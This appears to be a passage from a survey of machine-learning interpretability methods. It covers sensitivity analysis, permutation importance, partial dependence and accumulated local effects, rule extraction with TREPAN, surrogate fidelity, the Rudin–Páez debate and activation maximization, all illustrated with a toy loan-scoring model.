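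Engineers can also train a fast approximation of the slow program and analyse that instead. In the flood example, Iooss and Lemaître first calculated the indices for the cost of flooding directly. This took 70 million runs and was possible only because the model is a short formula. They then fitted an approximation to just 100 runs and repeated the analysis on it. Nine of the ten indices came within 15 per cent of the direct estimates. The approximation resembles the surrogate models used for interpretation, but it was built to save computing time and did not need to be readable.

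According to *Sensitivity analysis and uncertainty quantification of 1D models of the pulmonary circulation* (2018), earlier research found that Morris results agree well with total Sobol indices. However, the loan-score inputs all have a μ* of 2 but total indices that differ by a factor of two, because Sobol's formula squares the changes and so gives more weight to an occasional large one. Sobol indices also have stricter requirements. According to *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026), the inputs must be independent of each other and the output must be a single number. Independence is a reasonable assumption for many engineering models but rarely for data about people.

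### Permutation importance

Machine learning got its own version of this idea from Leo Breiman, the statistician who described the Rashomon effect. Breiman, in *Random Forests* (2001), introduced a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data. One tree can be readable, but hundreds together are not, and he needed another way to measure which input variables the forest relied on. His method has four steps:

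1. Measure the model's average error on a set of cases with known answers.
2. Shuffle the values of one input variable among the cases, leaving everything else in place.
3. Measure the average error again.
4. Subtract the first error from the second. Repeat with other random shuffles and average the results.

If the model relies on a variable, shuffling that variable's values should make its predictions worse. mlr3book's *Model Interpretation* advises testing this on cases that were not used in training, since a model's errors on its own training data are misleadingly small. In a random forest, each tree's random sample leaves out some cases, which can be used for this test. A lecture published by CUSO, a Swiss university network, shows how to use them to measure a variable's importance for a single case. The analyst takes only the trees trained without that case and counts how many more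 of them misclassify it after the shuffle. In the lecture's example, shuffling one variable raised the error for a case from 10 to 11 per cent, while shuffling another raised it to 35 per cent.

Suppose we use the loan-score model's own scores as the known answers, so that it starts with no error, and measure error as the squared difference. Shuffling a variable amounts to redrawing it, so the importances are 2 for the job, 4 for savings and 4 for payment record, the same as in Sobol's formula. The ranking is right, but the importances don't show that the effect of savings depends on payment record, and vice versa.

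The choice of error measure can change the answer. If we count wrong decisions instead, shuffling the job has no effect, because the job never decides an application. Shuffling savings or payment record reverses a quarter of the decisions. A bank's customers would probably care more about these numbers. SAS's *The HPFOREST Procedure* reports that Breiman recommended counting misclassified cases in 2001 but withdrew that advice in 2003 because he found the count too volatile when there are many variables. He then recommended the margin, which is the probability given to the correct class minus the highest probability given to any other.

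### Partial dependence and individual curves

Permutation importance measures how much a variable matters but not in which direction. Jerome Friedman's partial dependence, also from 2001, shows the direction as a curve. To find its height at a value v of the variable xⱼ, the analyst sets xⱼ to v in every case, leaves the other variables alone and averages the predictions:

PDⱼ(v) = (1/n) × Σ f(v, the other variables of case i)

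where n is the number of cases and the sum runs over all of them. Repeating this for other values of v produces the curve.

If we give all eight loan applicants savings, their average score is 3, and if we give none of them savings, it is 1. The partial dependence on savings therefore rises from 1 to 3. The first-order Sobol index is calculated from the same two averages, because both methods rely on splitting a function into parts that depend on one or a few inputs. Scholbeck and co-authors (2023) point out that this decomposition dates back to Wassily Hoeffding in 1948, and that machine-learning researchers redeveloped it under a new name.

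Averaging hides the interaction here just as it did in the regression, since the curves for the job and the payment record also rise from 1 to 3. Alex Goldstein and colleagues therefore proposed plotting a separate curve for each case, called an individual conditional expectation curve. For savings, the curves of the four possible combinations of job and payment record look like this:

| Job | Clean record | Score without savings | Score with savings |
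|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 2 | 2 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 4 |
| Yes | Yes | 2 | 6 |

Two curves are flat and two rise by 4, so the interaction is easy to see. With thousands of cases and dozens of variables, somebody still has to notice that the curves fall into groups and work out what distinguishes them.

The individual curves also explain single decisions. The refused applicant has a job and savings but no clean payment record, and scores 2. Without the job the score would fall by 2, without the savings it would not change, and with a clean record it would rise by 4, enough for approval. The payment record is therefore the reason for the refusal. But the zero for savings could mislead the applicant into thinking that the bank ignores them. Changing savings and the payment record together shows that savings do matter. An applicant with a job and a clean record but no savings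 also scores 2, so a clean record raises the score only if the applicant has savings. The number of such combinations grows quickly, with 435 pairs for 30 variables, so analysts rarely check them all.

### Two meanings of "global"

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers use "global" differently. In sensitivity analysis, it describes how widely the inputs vary. Sobol′ contrasts a derivative at one point with an analysis of the model over its whole range of inputs. In machine learning, it describes how much of the model an explanation covers. *Sampling, Intervention, Prediction, Aggregation* (Scholbeck, Molnar and colleagues, 2019) calls partial dependence global and an individual curve local because the curve concerns only one observation.

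Partial dependence and Sobol indices are global in both senses, but some methods are global in only one. An individual curve that shows how one applicant's score changes as income rises from zero to a million covers the whole range of income but explains only one person. Raising every applicant's income by one euro and averaging the changes in score describes the model's behaviour across the dataset, but tests only a small change in each income. A reader who sees the word "global" in a report on a model should check whether it refers to the range of the inputs or the scope of the explanation.

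### Gradients and saliency maps

Local sensitivity analysis returned to prominence with neural networks. A model's gradient is the list of its derivatives, the rates at which the output changes as each input changes very slightly. In 2010, David Baehrens and colleagues proposed explaining a single classification by the gradient of the predicted probability. In 2013, Karen Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to images. Their saliency maps show how strongly the score for a label, such as "dog", responds to a tiny change in each pixel, with the most influential pixels shown brightest. Later researchers randomised networks' weights to test whether the saliency maps changed.

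The definition of a gradient mentions only inputs and outputs, which suggests a model-agnostic method. Anyone can estimate a derivative by running the model twice:

[f(xⱼ + h) − f(xⱼ − h)] / 2h

where h is a small step and the other inputs stay fixed. Scholbeck and his 2019 co-authors note that statisticians had long used the same calculation, under the name "marginal effects", before somebody suggested it as a new method for machine learning.

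In practice, gradients are only partly model-agnostic. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, so estimating the gradient this way would take about 300,000 runs of the model. A neural network can compute the whole gradient in one backward pass, but that requires access to its internal parts. Some models have no useful gradient. A decision tree's output stays the same until an input crosses a cut-off and then jumps, so its derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Baehrens and colleagues dealt with such classifiers by fitting a smooth approximation to their predictions and differentiating that. This is presumably why Ribeiro and colleagues group this method with those that train a second model to explain the first.

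Gradients measure the effect of tiny changes, so they can also mislead when realistic changes are much larger. To calculate a gradient for the loan-score model, we have to treat its inputs as if they could take any value between 0 and 1. The refused applicant has S = 1 and P = 0, so the sum inside h = max(0, S + P − 1) is 0. At this point h has a corner, where it is flat on one side and rises on the other. Software usually takes the slope at the corner to be 0, which gives derivatives of 2 for the job, 0 for savings and 0 for the payment record. These derivatives suggest that only the job matters, but the applicant already has a job, and a clean payment record would get the loan approved.

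Interactions are another difficulty. In principle, a second derivative shows how the effect of one input changes with another. *Second Glance* (Shahid, Rahulamathavan and Dogan, 2024) explains that this fails for the many networks built from units like h, because they consist of flat or sloping pieces joined at corners. Their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, however strongly the inputs interact. The paper proposes training a second network to predict the first one's derivatives, then differentiating the second network. For the loan-score model, full steps are enough to measure the interaction. A clean record adds 4 points with savings and 0 without them, so the interaction is 4 points.

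### When inputs are correlated

Changing one input while holding the others fixed can create cases that never occur. If a dataset contains both floor area and number of rooms, shuffling the floor areas will produce some eight-room flats of 30 square metres. The model still returns a price for these flats, but it had no similar flats to learn from. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives*, argue that permutation importance, partial dependence and individual curves can be badly misleading when inputs depend strongly on each other, because these methods force the model to extrapolate and its behaviour on impossible cases affects the results.

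The bank whose past applicants had savings if and only if they had a clean record provides an extreme example. Half of them had both and half had neither. Four linear formulas fitted those data perfectly, and so does the loan-score model itself. All five models give every past applicant the same score, but shuffling produces very different importances, again measured by squared error:

| Model | Shuffling savings | Shuffling payment record |
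|---|---|---|
| 2J + 4S | 8 | 0 |
| 2J + 4P | 0 | 8 |
| 2J + 2S + 2P | 2 | 2 |
| 2J + 10S − 6P | 50 | 18 |
| 2J + 4h (the loan-score model) | 4 | 4 |

The importance of savings ranges from 0 to 50, and all of the variation comes from applicants of a kind the bank has never seen, who have either savings or a clean record but not both.

Engineers have less reason to worry about extrapolation. Scholbeck et al. (2023) observe that a simulation based on known processes can in good faith be run on any combination of inputs, because its equations are supposed to hold for all of them, whereas a trained model is based only on its data. They see some merit in the argument that an explanation can accurately include extrapolated predictions because the model really does make them, but they question the value of explaining predictions that reflect nothing real. That value depends on the purpose of the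 explanation. A researcher who wants to learn about housing should avoid the eight-room flats, but an auditor who wants to know how a bank's model will treat an unusual applicant needs to test such cases.

One remedy is to change inputs only by realistic amounts. Daniel Apley and Jingyu Zhu designed accumulated local effects for this purpose. To apply the method to floor area, the analyst

1. divides the range of floor areas into intervals, such as 50 to 60 square metres;
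2. takes the flats in each interval, predicts their prices with the area set to 60 and then to 50, and averages the differences;
3. adds up these averages from the smallest interval to the largest, and shifts the resulting curve so that its average is zero.

In mathematical terms, the height of the curve at x is

ALEⱼ(x) = ∫ E[∂f/∂xⱼ | xⱼ = z] dz − constant

where the integral runs from the smallest value of xⱼ up to x. A 55-square-metre flat never becomes a 200-square-metre one, so the model mostly stays within its experience. It would be simpler to average the predictions for small flats and for large flats and compare them, but this would credit floor area with the effect of the extra rooms. Taking differences within the same flat avoids that.

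The protection depends on narrow intervals. A yes/no variable has only one interval, from 0 to 1, so the method would still create made-up applicants with savings and no clean record. In the loan-score model, it estimates that savings raise the score by 2, as partial dependence does.

Permutation importance has a conditional version, in which the analyst shuffles a variable only among cases that have similar values of the others. Floor areas would then move only between flats with the same number of rooms. This requires a good estimate of how each variable depends on the rest, which is difficult with many variables and limited data. Unlike the ordinary version, it measures how much a variable contributes beyond the information already in the others. At the bank where savings and clean records always occur together, conditional shuffling changes nothing, so both variables get an importance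 of zero in all five models, even in 2J + 4S, which uses savings.

Leave-one-covariate-out, a method that Jing Lei and colleagues described in 2018, avoids artificial cases altogether ("covariate" is another word for an input variable). The analyst removes a variable from the data, trains the model again and measures how much worse it predicts:

LOCOⱼ = error of the model trained without xⱼ − error of the full model

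With eight equally common loan applicants, the importances are 1 for the job and 2 each for savings and payment record. These are half the permutation values, because the retrained model makes the best possible prediction without the variable, while the original model, given shuffled data, relies on a wrong value. The method requires one extra round of training per variable, which is easy for a small regression but impractical for a large network.

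Correlation affects this method too. At the bank with perfectly matched inputs, a model can lose either savings or the payment record without getting worse, because the two carry the same information. Both therefore have an importance of zero, but an analyst who dropped both for that reason would raise the average squared error by 4. Scholbeck and co-authors (2019) make the more basic objection that retraining doesn't help to evaluate a single model. A bank that has to explain the scores it gave needs to analyse the model that produced them. Retraining suits a bank that is deciding whether to keep collecting a piece of data.

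### One recipe for many methods

Apart from leave-one-covariate-out, these methods have a similar structure, which Scholbeck et al. (2019) divide into four stages. The analyst chooses some cases (sampling), changes their input values (intervention), runs the model on the changed cases (prediction) and combines the results (aggregation). The framework covers machine-learning methods, but Morris screening and Sobol indices also fit it. The table leaves out the prediction stage, which is the same for all these methods, and gives the results for the original loan-score model with independent inputs.

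| Method | Sample | Intervention | Aggregation | J | S | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual curve | The refused applicant | Switch one input | None | −2 | 0 | +4 |
| Partial dependence | All cases | Set one input to each value in turn | Average at each value | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Accumulated local effects | All cases | Move one input to both ends of its interval | Average the differences, then add up the intervals | +2 | +2 | +2 |
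| Permutation importance | All cases | Shuffle one input | Average the increase in error | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Morris screening | Random grid points | Move one input by a fixed step | Average size (standard deviation) | 2 (0) | 2 (2) | 2 (2) |
| Total Sobol index | Random points | Redraw one input | Half the average squared change, divided by the variance | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The recipe helps explain why methods disagree. Partial dependence and permutation importance run the model on much the same changed cases but combine the results differently. Partial dependence averages the predictions, so gains of 4 and 0 become 2, while permutation importance averages squared errors, which gives the gain of 4 more weight. Combining the same runs differently can therefore show something that the average hides. If the changed cases are unrealistic, however, no way of combining the runs will help, because the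 problem arises at the intervention stage.

In the 2023 position paper, Scholbeck and colleagues go further and argue that interpreting machine-learning models is itself a form of sensitivity analysis. They describe machine learning as a chain of functions, in which a training procedure turns settings and data into a model, and the model then goes into an explanation method. An analyst can vary the inputs of any function in the chain. For example, they could change the training settings and measure the effect on accuracy, or change the sample of cases used for a partial dependence curve and see whether the curve moves.

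They also give practical reasons for joining the two fields. Engineers routinely screen many inputs with a method that needs little computation and save a more demanding one for those that remain, as in the flood example. They also decide beforehand whether to rank the most important inputs or find the ones they can safely ignore, and choose a measure to suit. In machine learning, by contrast, the method often determines what "importance" means, and scores from different methods often can't be compared. Engineers were also grouping related inputs decades before machine-learning researchers took an interest. Engineers can learn from machine learning too, because it has had to deal with correlated data. One result they can use is Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs.

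The case is convincing for methods that query a model with changed inputs, where the two fields have each invented some of the same techniques. It is weaker for the model-specific methods that Scholbeck and colleagues also include. As they argue, a regression coefficient or a split in a decision tree also describes how the output responds to an input. But an analyst who reads a coefficient does not have to choose which cases to change or how far to change them, and those choices cause most of the difficulties with correlated inputs. Scholbeck and colleagues do not claim to cover every interpretation method, and they set questions of causality aside.

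## Rule extraction and global surrogate models, from the 1990s

Sensitivity analysis produces numbers and curves, but in the late 1980s some neural-network researchers wanted rules, such as "if the applicant has savings and a clean payment record, approve the loan". In *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023) date the first rule-extraction method to 1988. They found that publications surged in the 1990s, then declined, possibly because interest in neural networks faded, and have recently increased again.

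### Why researchers wanted rules

Neural networks were harder to explain than expert systems, which drew conclusions from explicit if-then rules. A user could see which rules an expert system had applied to reach a conclusion, whereas a network had only weights to inspect. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, warned that trained networks might never reach their full potential without some means of explanation.

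*Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines* (Diederich, 2008) restates the survey's reasons for extracting rules. Air traffic controllers, power plant operators and surgeons could not be expected to rely on a system that nobody could inspect. Rules would let engineers compare a network with its specification, though not prove that the network meets it. An experienced user might predict from the rules where sparse training data would make the network fail. The rules might also reveal relationships in the data that nobody had noticed.

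In *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996), Craven argued for extracting readable rules from a trained network, rather than training a decision tree from the start, because networks predict better on some problems. Craven defined rule extraction as producing a description of a trained network that people can understand and that closely approximates the network's predictions. Researchers now call such a description a global surrogate. The first regression on the eight loan scores was also a global surrogate by this definition.

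Rules can be hard to read. Diederich points out that many extraction methods produce large sets of long rules, and that a rule base with hundreds of conditions per rule explains very little.

### The 1995 classification

Andrews and his co-authors proposed five criteria for comparing extraction methods:

1. Expressive power is the form the rules can take, from simple combinations of yes/no conditions to weighted sums of several inputs.
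2. Translucency is how far the method looks inside the network.
3. Portability is whether the method works on networks of any design, or only on those with a special structure or training procedure.
4. Rule quality covers accuracy on new cases, fidelity to the network, comprehensibility (measured by the number of rules and conditions) and consistency, which means that the rules still classify new cases the same way after somebody retrains the network.
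5. Algorithmic complexity is how much computation the method needs.

The methods fall into three classes by translucency. A decompositional method extracts rules from each hidden and output unit separately and then joins them into rules for the whole network. A pedagogical method treats the network as a black box and looks for rules that connect its inputs directly to its outputs. An eclectic method examines the units but produces rules that connect inputs directly to outputs.

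El Mekkaoui and colleagues liken translucency to the modern distinction between model-specific and model-agnostic methods, and the match is close. Pedagogical methods need only inputs and outputs, so they are not limited to neural networks, although the 1995 survey did not stress this because it covered only neural networks. Decompositional and eclectic methods are model-specific because they depend on the network's units.

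### How TREPAN works

The best-known pedagogical method is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik introduced in the mid-1990s in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. It builds a decision tree by using the trained network as an "oracle" that classifies any case the algorithm submits.

1. Run the network on the training examples and replace their known answers with its outputs.
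2. Start with a tree that consists of a single node, which all cases reach.
3. Choose the node where a split could do most to improve the tree's match with the network.
4. Gather a minimum number of cases for that node (1,000 in the experiments), generating new ones if there are too few training examples, and use them to choose a split.
5. Generate more cases for each new branch to decide whether it needs splitting again.
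6. Repeat from step 3 until no node needs splitting or the tree reaches a size limit.

Step 3 ranks the nodes by

reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the estimated share of all cases that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the share of those cases on which the tree agrees with the network. A node that handles 40 per cent of cases and gets a tenth of them wrong has a score of 0.04. It therefore comes before a node that handles 5 per cent and gets half of them wrong, with a score of 0.025. Conventional algorithms finish one branch before starting the next, so a size limit could leave them with a detailed description of a rare kind of case.

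Ordinary trees run out of data as they grow. Four even splits of 300 patients leave fewer than 20 in each branch. TREPAN avoids this problem by generating as many extra cases as it needs in step 4. It draws each variable's value at random from that variable's distribution in the training data, subject to the conditions that lead to the node. Because it draws the variables separately, it can also produce unrealistic combinations, such as the eight-room flats of 30 square metres that make permutation importance unreliable.

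TREPAN can split on several conditions at once with an m-of-n test, which checks whether at least m of n conditions hold, for example whether a pathas at least 5 of 10 symptoms. Writing that test in ordinary logic would mean listing 252 combinations of five symptoms. The algorithm starts with the single condition that best separates the network's classes. It then keeps adding conditions, each time either leaving m the same or raising it by one, as long as the separation improves.

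A branch becomes a leaf, with no further splits, once TREPAN is confident that nearly all its cases belong to one class. If p is the share of the most common class, the rule is

probability that p < 1 − ε is less than δ

Craven and Shavlik set both ε and δ to 0.05, so p must be at least 95 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. If every generated case gets the same classification, about 59 are enough, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. The rule saves computation, but it can miss exceptions that make up a few per cent of a leaf's cases.

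### The experiment on four datasets

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins), finding the parts of DNA that code for proteins, and classifying members of the US Congress by their votes. They limited its trees to 15 internal nodes (nodes that contain a split). They compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns a tree directly from the data.

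| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | C4.5 internal nodes | TREPAN internal nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

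The extracted trees were more accurate than the directly trained ones on every task, though the difference on promoters was small enough to be due to chance. Much of the improvement probably came from learning from the network's predictions, with extra cases added where needed. The m-of-n splits alone do not explain it, because ID2-of-3, an algorithm that learns such splits directly from the data, reached only 74.6 per cent on heart disease.

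The node counts somewhat understate the size of TREPAN's trees, because one node can contain many conditions. If every condition is counted, TREPAN's protein-coding tree is still much smaller than C4.5's (36 against 155), but its promoter tree is about twice as large (23.8 against 11.2). Craven and Shavlik concluded from size that the two kinds of tree were equally comprehensible, but did not test whether people understood them.

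Fidelity and accuracy can differ, as the promoter results show. The tree and the network disagreed on 14.3 per cent of sequences. Each sequence either is a promoter or is not, so one of the two was right every time. The network was 3 percentage points more accurate overall, so it was right in about 8.7 of those 14.3 points and the tree in the other 5.6. All 14.3 points count against the tree's fidelity, including those where it classified the sequence correctly.

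Craven and Shavlik said that TREPAN could also extract trees from other opaque systems, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a new case by looking up the most similar stored ones. TREPAN was therefore model-agnostic in today's sense, although they designed it for neural networks. Martens and colleagues (2008) later used it to extract a tree from a support vector machine built for credit scoring.

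### TREPAN on the loan-score model

For the loan-score model, TREPAN first labels the eight applicants with the bank's decisions. A single-node tree would refuse everyone and agree with the model on six of the eight, so the node's score is 1 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.25.

The algorithm then looks for a split. Knowing whether an applicant has a job does not help predict the decision, because one in four applicants gets a loan with or without a job. Savings and payment record help equally, so suppose the algorithm starts with savings. Adding the payment record and raising m to 2 gives the split "at least 2 of savings, clean record". This separates the two approved applicants from the six refused ones, and the tree is finished.

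This single split reproduces every decision. It also explains the test case well, in which the refused applicant has savings but no clean record and so meets one of the two conditions. The rule shows that a clean record would bring approval and that the savings would count towards it. Neither the individual curves nor the gradient showed this.

But the rule leaves out the job, even though having one adds 2 points to every applicant's score. This doesn't matter while the bank approves loans at 4 points. If the bank raised the threshold to 5, only the applicant with all three advantages would pass, so a job would become essential, and nobody could predict that from the extracted rule.

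### Reading the units instead

A decompositional method finds the same rule by analyzing the network's individual units. Duch's tutorial *Understanding the data* describes an early one, SUBSET, which looks for every combination of a unit's inputs that is enough to activate it. For the hidden unit in the loan-score model, the only such combination is savings with a clean record. At the output, the hidden unit is enough for approval by itself, so the rule is "if savings and clean record, approve". The analyst also learns that a job counts toward approval but is not enough by itself.

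The difficulty is that a unit with 30 inputs has more than a billion combinations. Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, worked with networks that start from experts' rules, which makes the weights more orderly. In their M-of-N method, as Duch describes it, the analyst groups inputs with similar weights, gives each group its average weight, drops the groups that make no difference, and writes one rule per unit. Savings and payment record both have a weight of 1, so they would form a group, and the rule would again be "at least 2 of savings, clean record".

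Such shortcuts help, but no method is fast in every case. Diederich cites a proof by Mostefa Golea that finding the shortest set of logical rules for a trained network is computationally hard in the worst case. Finding the best m-of-n rule is hard even for a single-layer network.

Some networks can be converted into a tree exactly. Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020), in *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, do this for networks built from units like h, which are either switched off or pass on a weighted sum. Their tree tests each hidden unit in turn to see whether it is on. Once that is settled for every unit, the rest of the network is an ordinary linear formula. The loan-score model has one hidden unit, so the tree has one test:

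- if S + P − 1 > 0, score = 2J + 4(S + P − 1)
- otherwise, score = 2J

Unlike TREPAN's rule, this tree reproduces every score as well as every decision, and it includes the job.

Every extra hidden unit can double the size of the tree. Nguyen and colleagues used networks with only ten hidden units, which allow up to 1,024 combinations of on and off. Many of these combinations are contradictory. After the researchers removed them and pruned the trees, the average number of rules ranged from about 10 to 282 across 20 problems. Each rule had 9 to 11 parts on average, and the conditions were weighted sums of the inputs. With 100 hidden units there would be about 10³⁰ combinations, though many would be contradictory.

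The pedagogical method they used for comparison was C5, a successor to C4.5, trained on the networks' outputs. Its rules averaged only one to seven conditions, each on a single variable, and its fidelity ranged from 85 to almost 100 per cent. It did badly when the boundary between classes was diagonal, because single-variable splits can only approximate a diagonal in steps. For a network that steered a simulated sheepdog, C5 needed 1,098 rules, compared with 282 for the exact tree.

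The paper also tests an eclectic method, which trains a C5 tree on the last hidden layer and uses the weights to translate the tree's conditions back into input variables. On a skin colour dataset, this method produced 8 rules on average, compared with 48 for ordinary C5 and 29 for the exact tree, and its fidelity was slightly higher than that of C5. Many of the conditions are still weighted sums, so even a short list of rules can take a long time to read.

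### Measuring fidelity

Most global surrogates today are simpler to build than TREPAN. In *ReasonX* (2026), for example, the user trains a network, records its predictions on the training data and fits a decision tree at most three levels deep to those predictions. How far anyone can trust the tree depends on its fidelity to the network. The usual measure of fidelity is the percentage of cases on which the two models agree for decisions, and R-squared for numerical outputs.

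The choice matters even for the loan-score model. The linear surrogate −1 + 2J + 2S + 2P has an R-squared of 0.75. We can also turn TREPAN's split into a surrogate for the score by predicting the average in each branch, which is 5 for approved applicants and 1 for the others. Both surrogates have squared errors that add up to 8, so the split's R-squared is also 0.75. But the linear surrogate gives a job the same weight as savings, while the split ignores jobs. Their decisions differ too. With a threshold of 4, the linear surrogate wrongly refuses the applicant with savings and a clean record but no job, so it agrees with the model on seven of the eight applicants, while the split agrees on all eight.

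Fidelity also depends on the cases used to measure it. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) makes this explicit by describing the design of a surrogate as minimising

mismatch with the model on a chosen set of cases + λ × complexity

where λ sets how much fidelity the analyst will give up for a simpler surrogate. Take the bank whose past applicants had savings if and only if they had a clean record. The rule "approve anyone with savings" matches all of the loan-score model's decisions on those applicants. On all eight possible applicants it matches only six, and one of its two mistakes is our refused applicant, whom it would approve. TREPAN's generated cases would have exposed the error, so unrealistic combinations are sometimes useful.

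A surrogate can agree with its model on most cases and still fail completely on a rare class. Diederich trained a support vector machine to detect emotional content in business news from the Persian Gulf, then fitted a tree to its classifications of 120 articles, of which only 8 were positive. The tree matched 98.3 per cent of the classifications it had learned from. In cross-validation, which tests a model on cases held back from training, it disagreed with the support vector machine on 13.3 per cent of the articles and missed almost all the positive ones. A rule that labelled every article negative would have agreed on 93 per cent. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes calculating fidelity separately for each class to avoid this problem. The negative-only rule would then score 100 per cent on the negative class and zero on the positive class.

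A single surrogate can also hide differences in how the model behaves across regions, as the linear surrogate does with the effect of savings. *Context-Adaptive Inference* recommends marking the regions where a global surrogate is unreliable and reporting where it disagrees with local surrogates. A local surrogate is fitted to the model's behaviour near one case, and LIME is the best-known method for doing this.

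Even a surrogate that matches the model closely may miss what made the model worth using. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measured how well surrogates matched neural networks on synthetic and real regression problems. Some had high fidelity but did not reproduce the networks' advantage over simpler models, and in several cases they predicted worse than a linear formula trained directly on the data. If the loan scores exactly matched the borrowers' true outcomes, a linear formula trained on those outcomes would be identical to the linear surrogate, and the quarter of the variance that the surrogate missed would be exactly what the network had added.

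TREPAN's trees, by contrast, were more accurate than trees trained directly on the data. The results are compatible because TREPAN could use m-of-n splits and obtain extra cases, and because its fidelity was measured on classes rather than by R-squared. Eshbaugh's finding matters most to people who hope to use a surrogate to learn about the world. An auditor who wants to know what the model does needs a surrogate that also copies the model's mistakes.

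### Rudin's objection and Páez's defence

Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) rejects using surrogates for decisions that seriously affect people's lives. A surrogate with perfect fidelity would make the original model unnecessary, she argues, and any other surrogate is wrong about some cases. If it agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong. Even when the two agree, the surrogate may use different variables. Rudin also finds that, on structured data with meaningful variables, interpretable models can often be about as accurate as black boxes, and she argues that developers should train one from the start.

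TREPAN's split on the loan-score model supports her conclusion, although it seems to be a counterexample because it is simpler than the model and matches every decision. A bank that cared only about decisions could use the split and discard the network. The heart-disease result is less clear. A hospital that replaced the network with the extracted tree would lose 2.7 points of accuracy, but the tree is 10.8 points better than the one C4.5 learned from the data. The network was therefore useful for producing a readable model, whether the hospital used the tree or kept the network.

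In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez defends surrogates by comparing them to toy models in science. Boyle's law, for example, helps people understand gases even though it falsely treats gas molecules as infinitely small particles that never collide. Páez agrees with Rudin that a surrogate with all the detail restored would be the original model. He also accepts that many surrogates can be equally accurate, so none can be said to show the model's true structure. He values surrogates for what they enable people to do, such as correctly predicting how the model's output would change if an input changed.

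Páez requires that a surrogate approximate the original model's performance reasonably well and that user studies show its intended readers understand it. One of his examples, a decision tree that Osbert Bastani and colleagues extracted from a random forest that predicted diabetes risk, meets both conditions to some extent. The tree was less accurate than the forest but better than other simple models, and people answered more questions about high-risk groups correctly with it than with a list of rules. Páez suggests that patients could use the tree to see how lower cholesterol and less tobacco would change their predicted risk, though he concedes that a surrogate does not supply causal knowledge.

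His other two main examples, a set of rules for predicting strokes and a checklist for deciding whether to release defendants before trial, support Rudin's argument better than his own. The checklist uses only age and past failures to appear in court, yet on 165,000 cases it did as well as random forests with 64 variables. In both examples, researchers trained a readable model directly on the data, and it performed about as well as a black box, so they did not need to explain one.

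Páez's defence is stronger when the person seeking an explanation cannot replace the model, as with an outside auditor or a patient who wants a rough idea of how a hospital's system works. It is weaker for an American lender, who must tell a refused applicant which factors the scoring system actually used. If savings and clean payment records always occurred together in the lender's past data, a surrogate could match every past decision using savings even though the scoring system used payment records.

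## Maximum activation analysis in image networks, from 2009

Rules and coefficients are readable only if each input variable means something on its own, and a single pixel does not. A rule such as "if pixel 8,412 is brighter than 0.6" would not explain how a network recognises a cat. Researchers studying image networks have therefore often examined the neurons between the pixels and the label. A neuron's activation is the number it outputs for a given input, like the value of h in the loan-score model. In maximum activation analysis, researchers look for the inputs that make this number largest.

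Neuroscientists had already done this with brain cells. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) cites a study that recorded single cells while people looked at many pictures. One cell responded to pictures of the actress Halle Berry's face, to pictures of her in costume and to her printed name.

In an image network, analysts usually study a channel, which is a group of neurons that apply the same weights at every position in the image. They average its activation over all positions. "Unit" can mean either a channel or a single neuron.

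### Searching for an image or generating one

The simpler way to find what activates a unit is to run the network on a large set of photographs and look at the few that activate it most. These real images are easy to recognise, but they contain many things at once. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if a picture of a lawn mower on grass activates a unit, the grass may be partly responsible. The dataset may also lack the most informative images, and an outside analyst may not know which images the network was trained on.

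Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, argued that there was no need to restrict the search to existing images. They treated the task as an optimisation problem over all possible inputs. In the form that later researchers used, the aim is to maximise

a(x) − λR(x)

where a(x) is the unit's activation for the image x, R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The usual method is gradient ascent:

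1. Start with an image of random pixels.
2. Run the network, then work backwards through it to calculate how the objective would change with each pixel.
3. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the objective: x ← x + η × ∂[a(x) − λR(x)]/∂x, where η is the step size.
4. Repeat until the objective hardly rises any more.

Training a network uses almost the same procedure but adjusts the weights, which stay fixed here. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still gives this update step, without the penalty, and notes that it works on any network whose gradients can be calculated. A saliency map also uses a gradient with respect to the pixels but leaves the image unchanged.

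Erhan and colleagues tried the method on networks trained on handwritten digits and on patches of photographs 12 pixels wide. They rescaled the image after every step, instead of using a penalty, so that its norm (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values) matched that of the average training example. They started from nine random images for each unit. To their surprise, most led to roughly the same pattern, such as a corner or something like a digit. Each pattern mostly activated its own unit and not the others. With patches 20 pixels wide, however, different starting images led to different results, and the researchers doubted that units in networks for larger images would have such simple descriptions.

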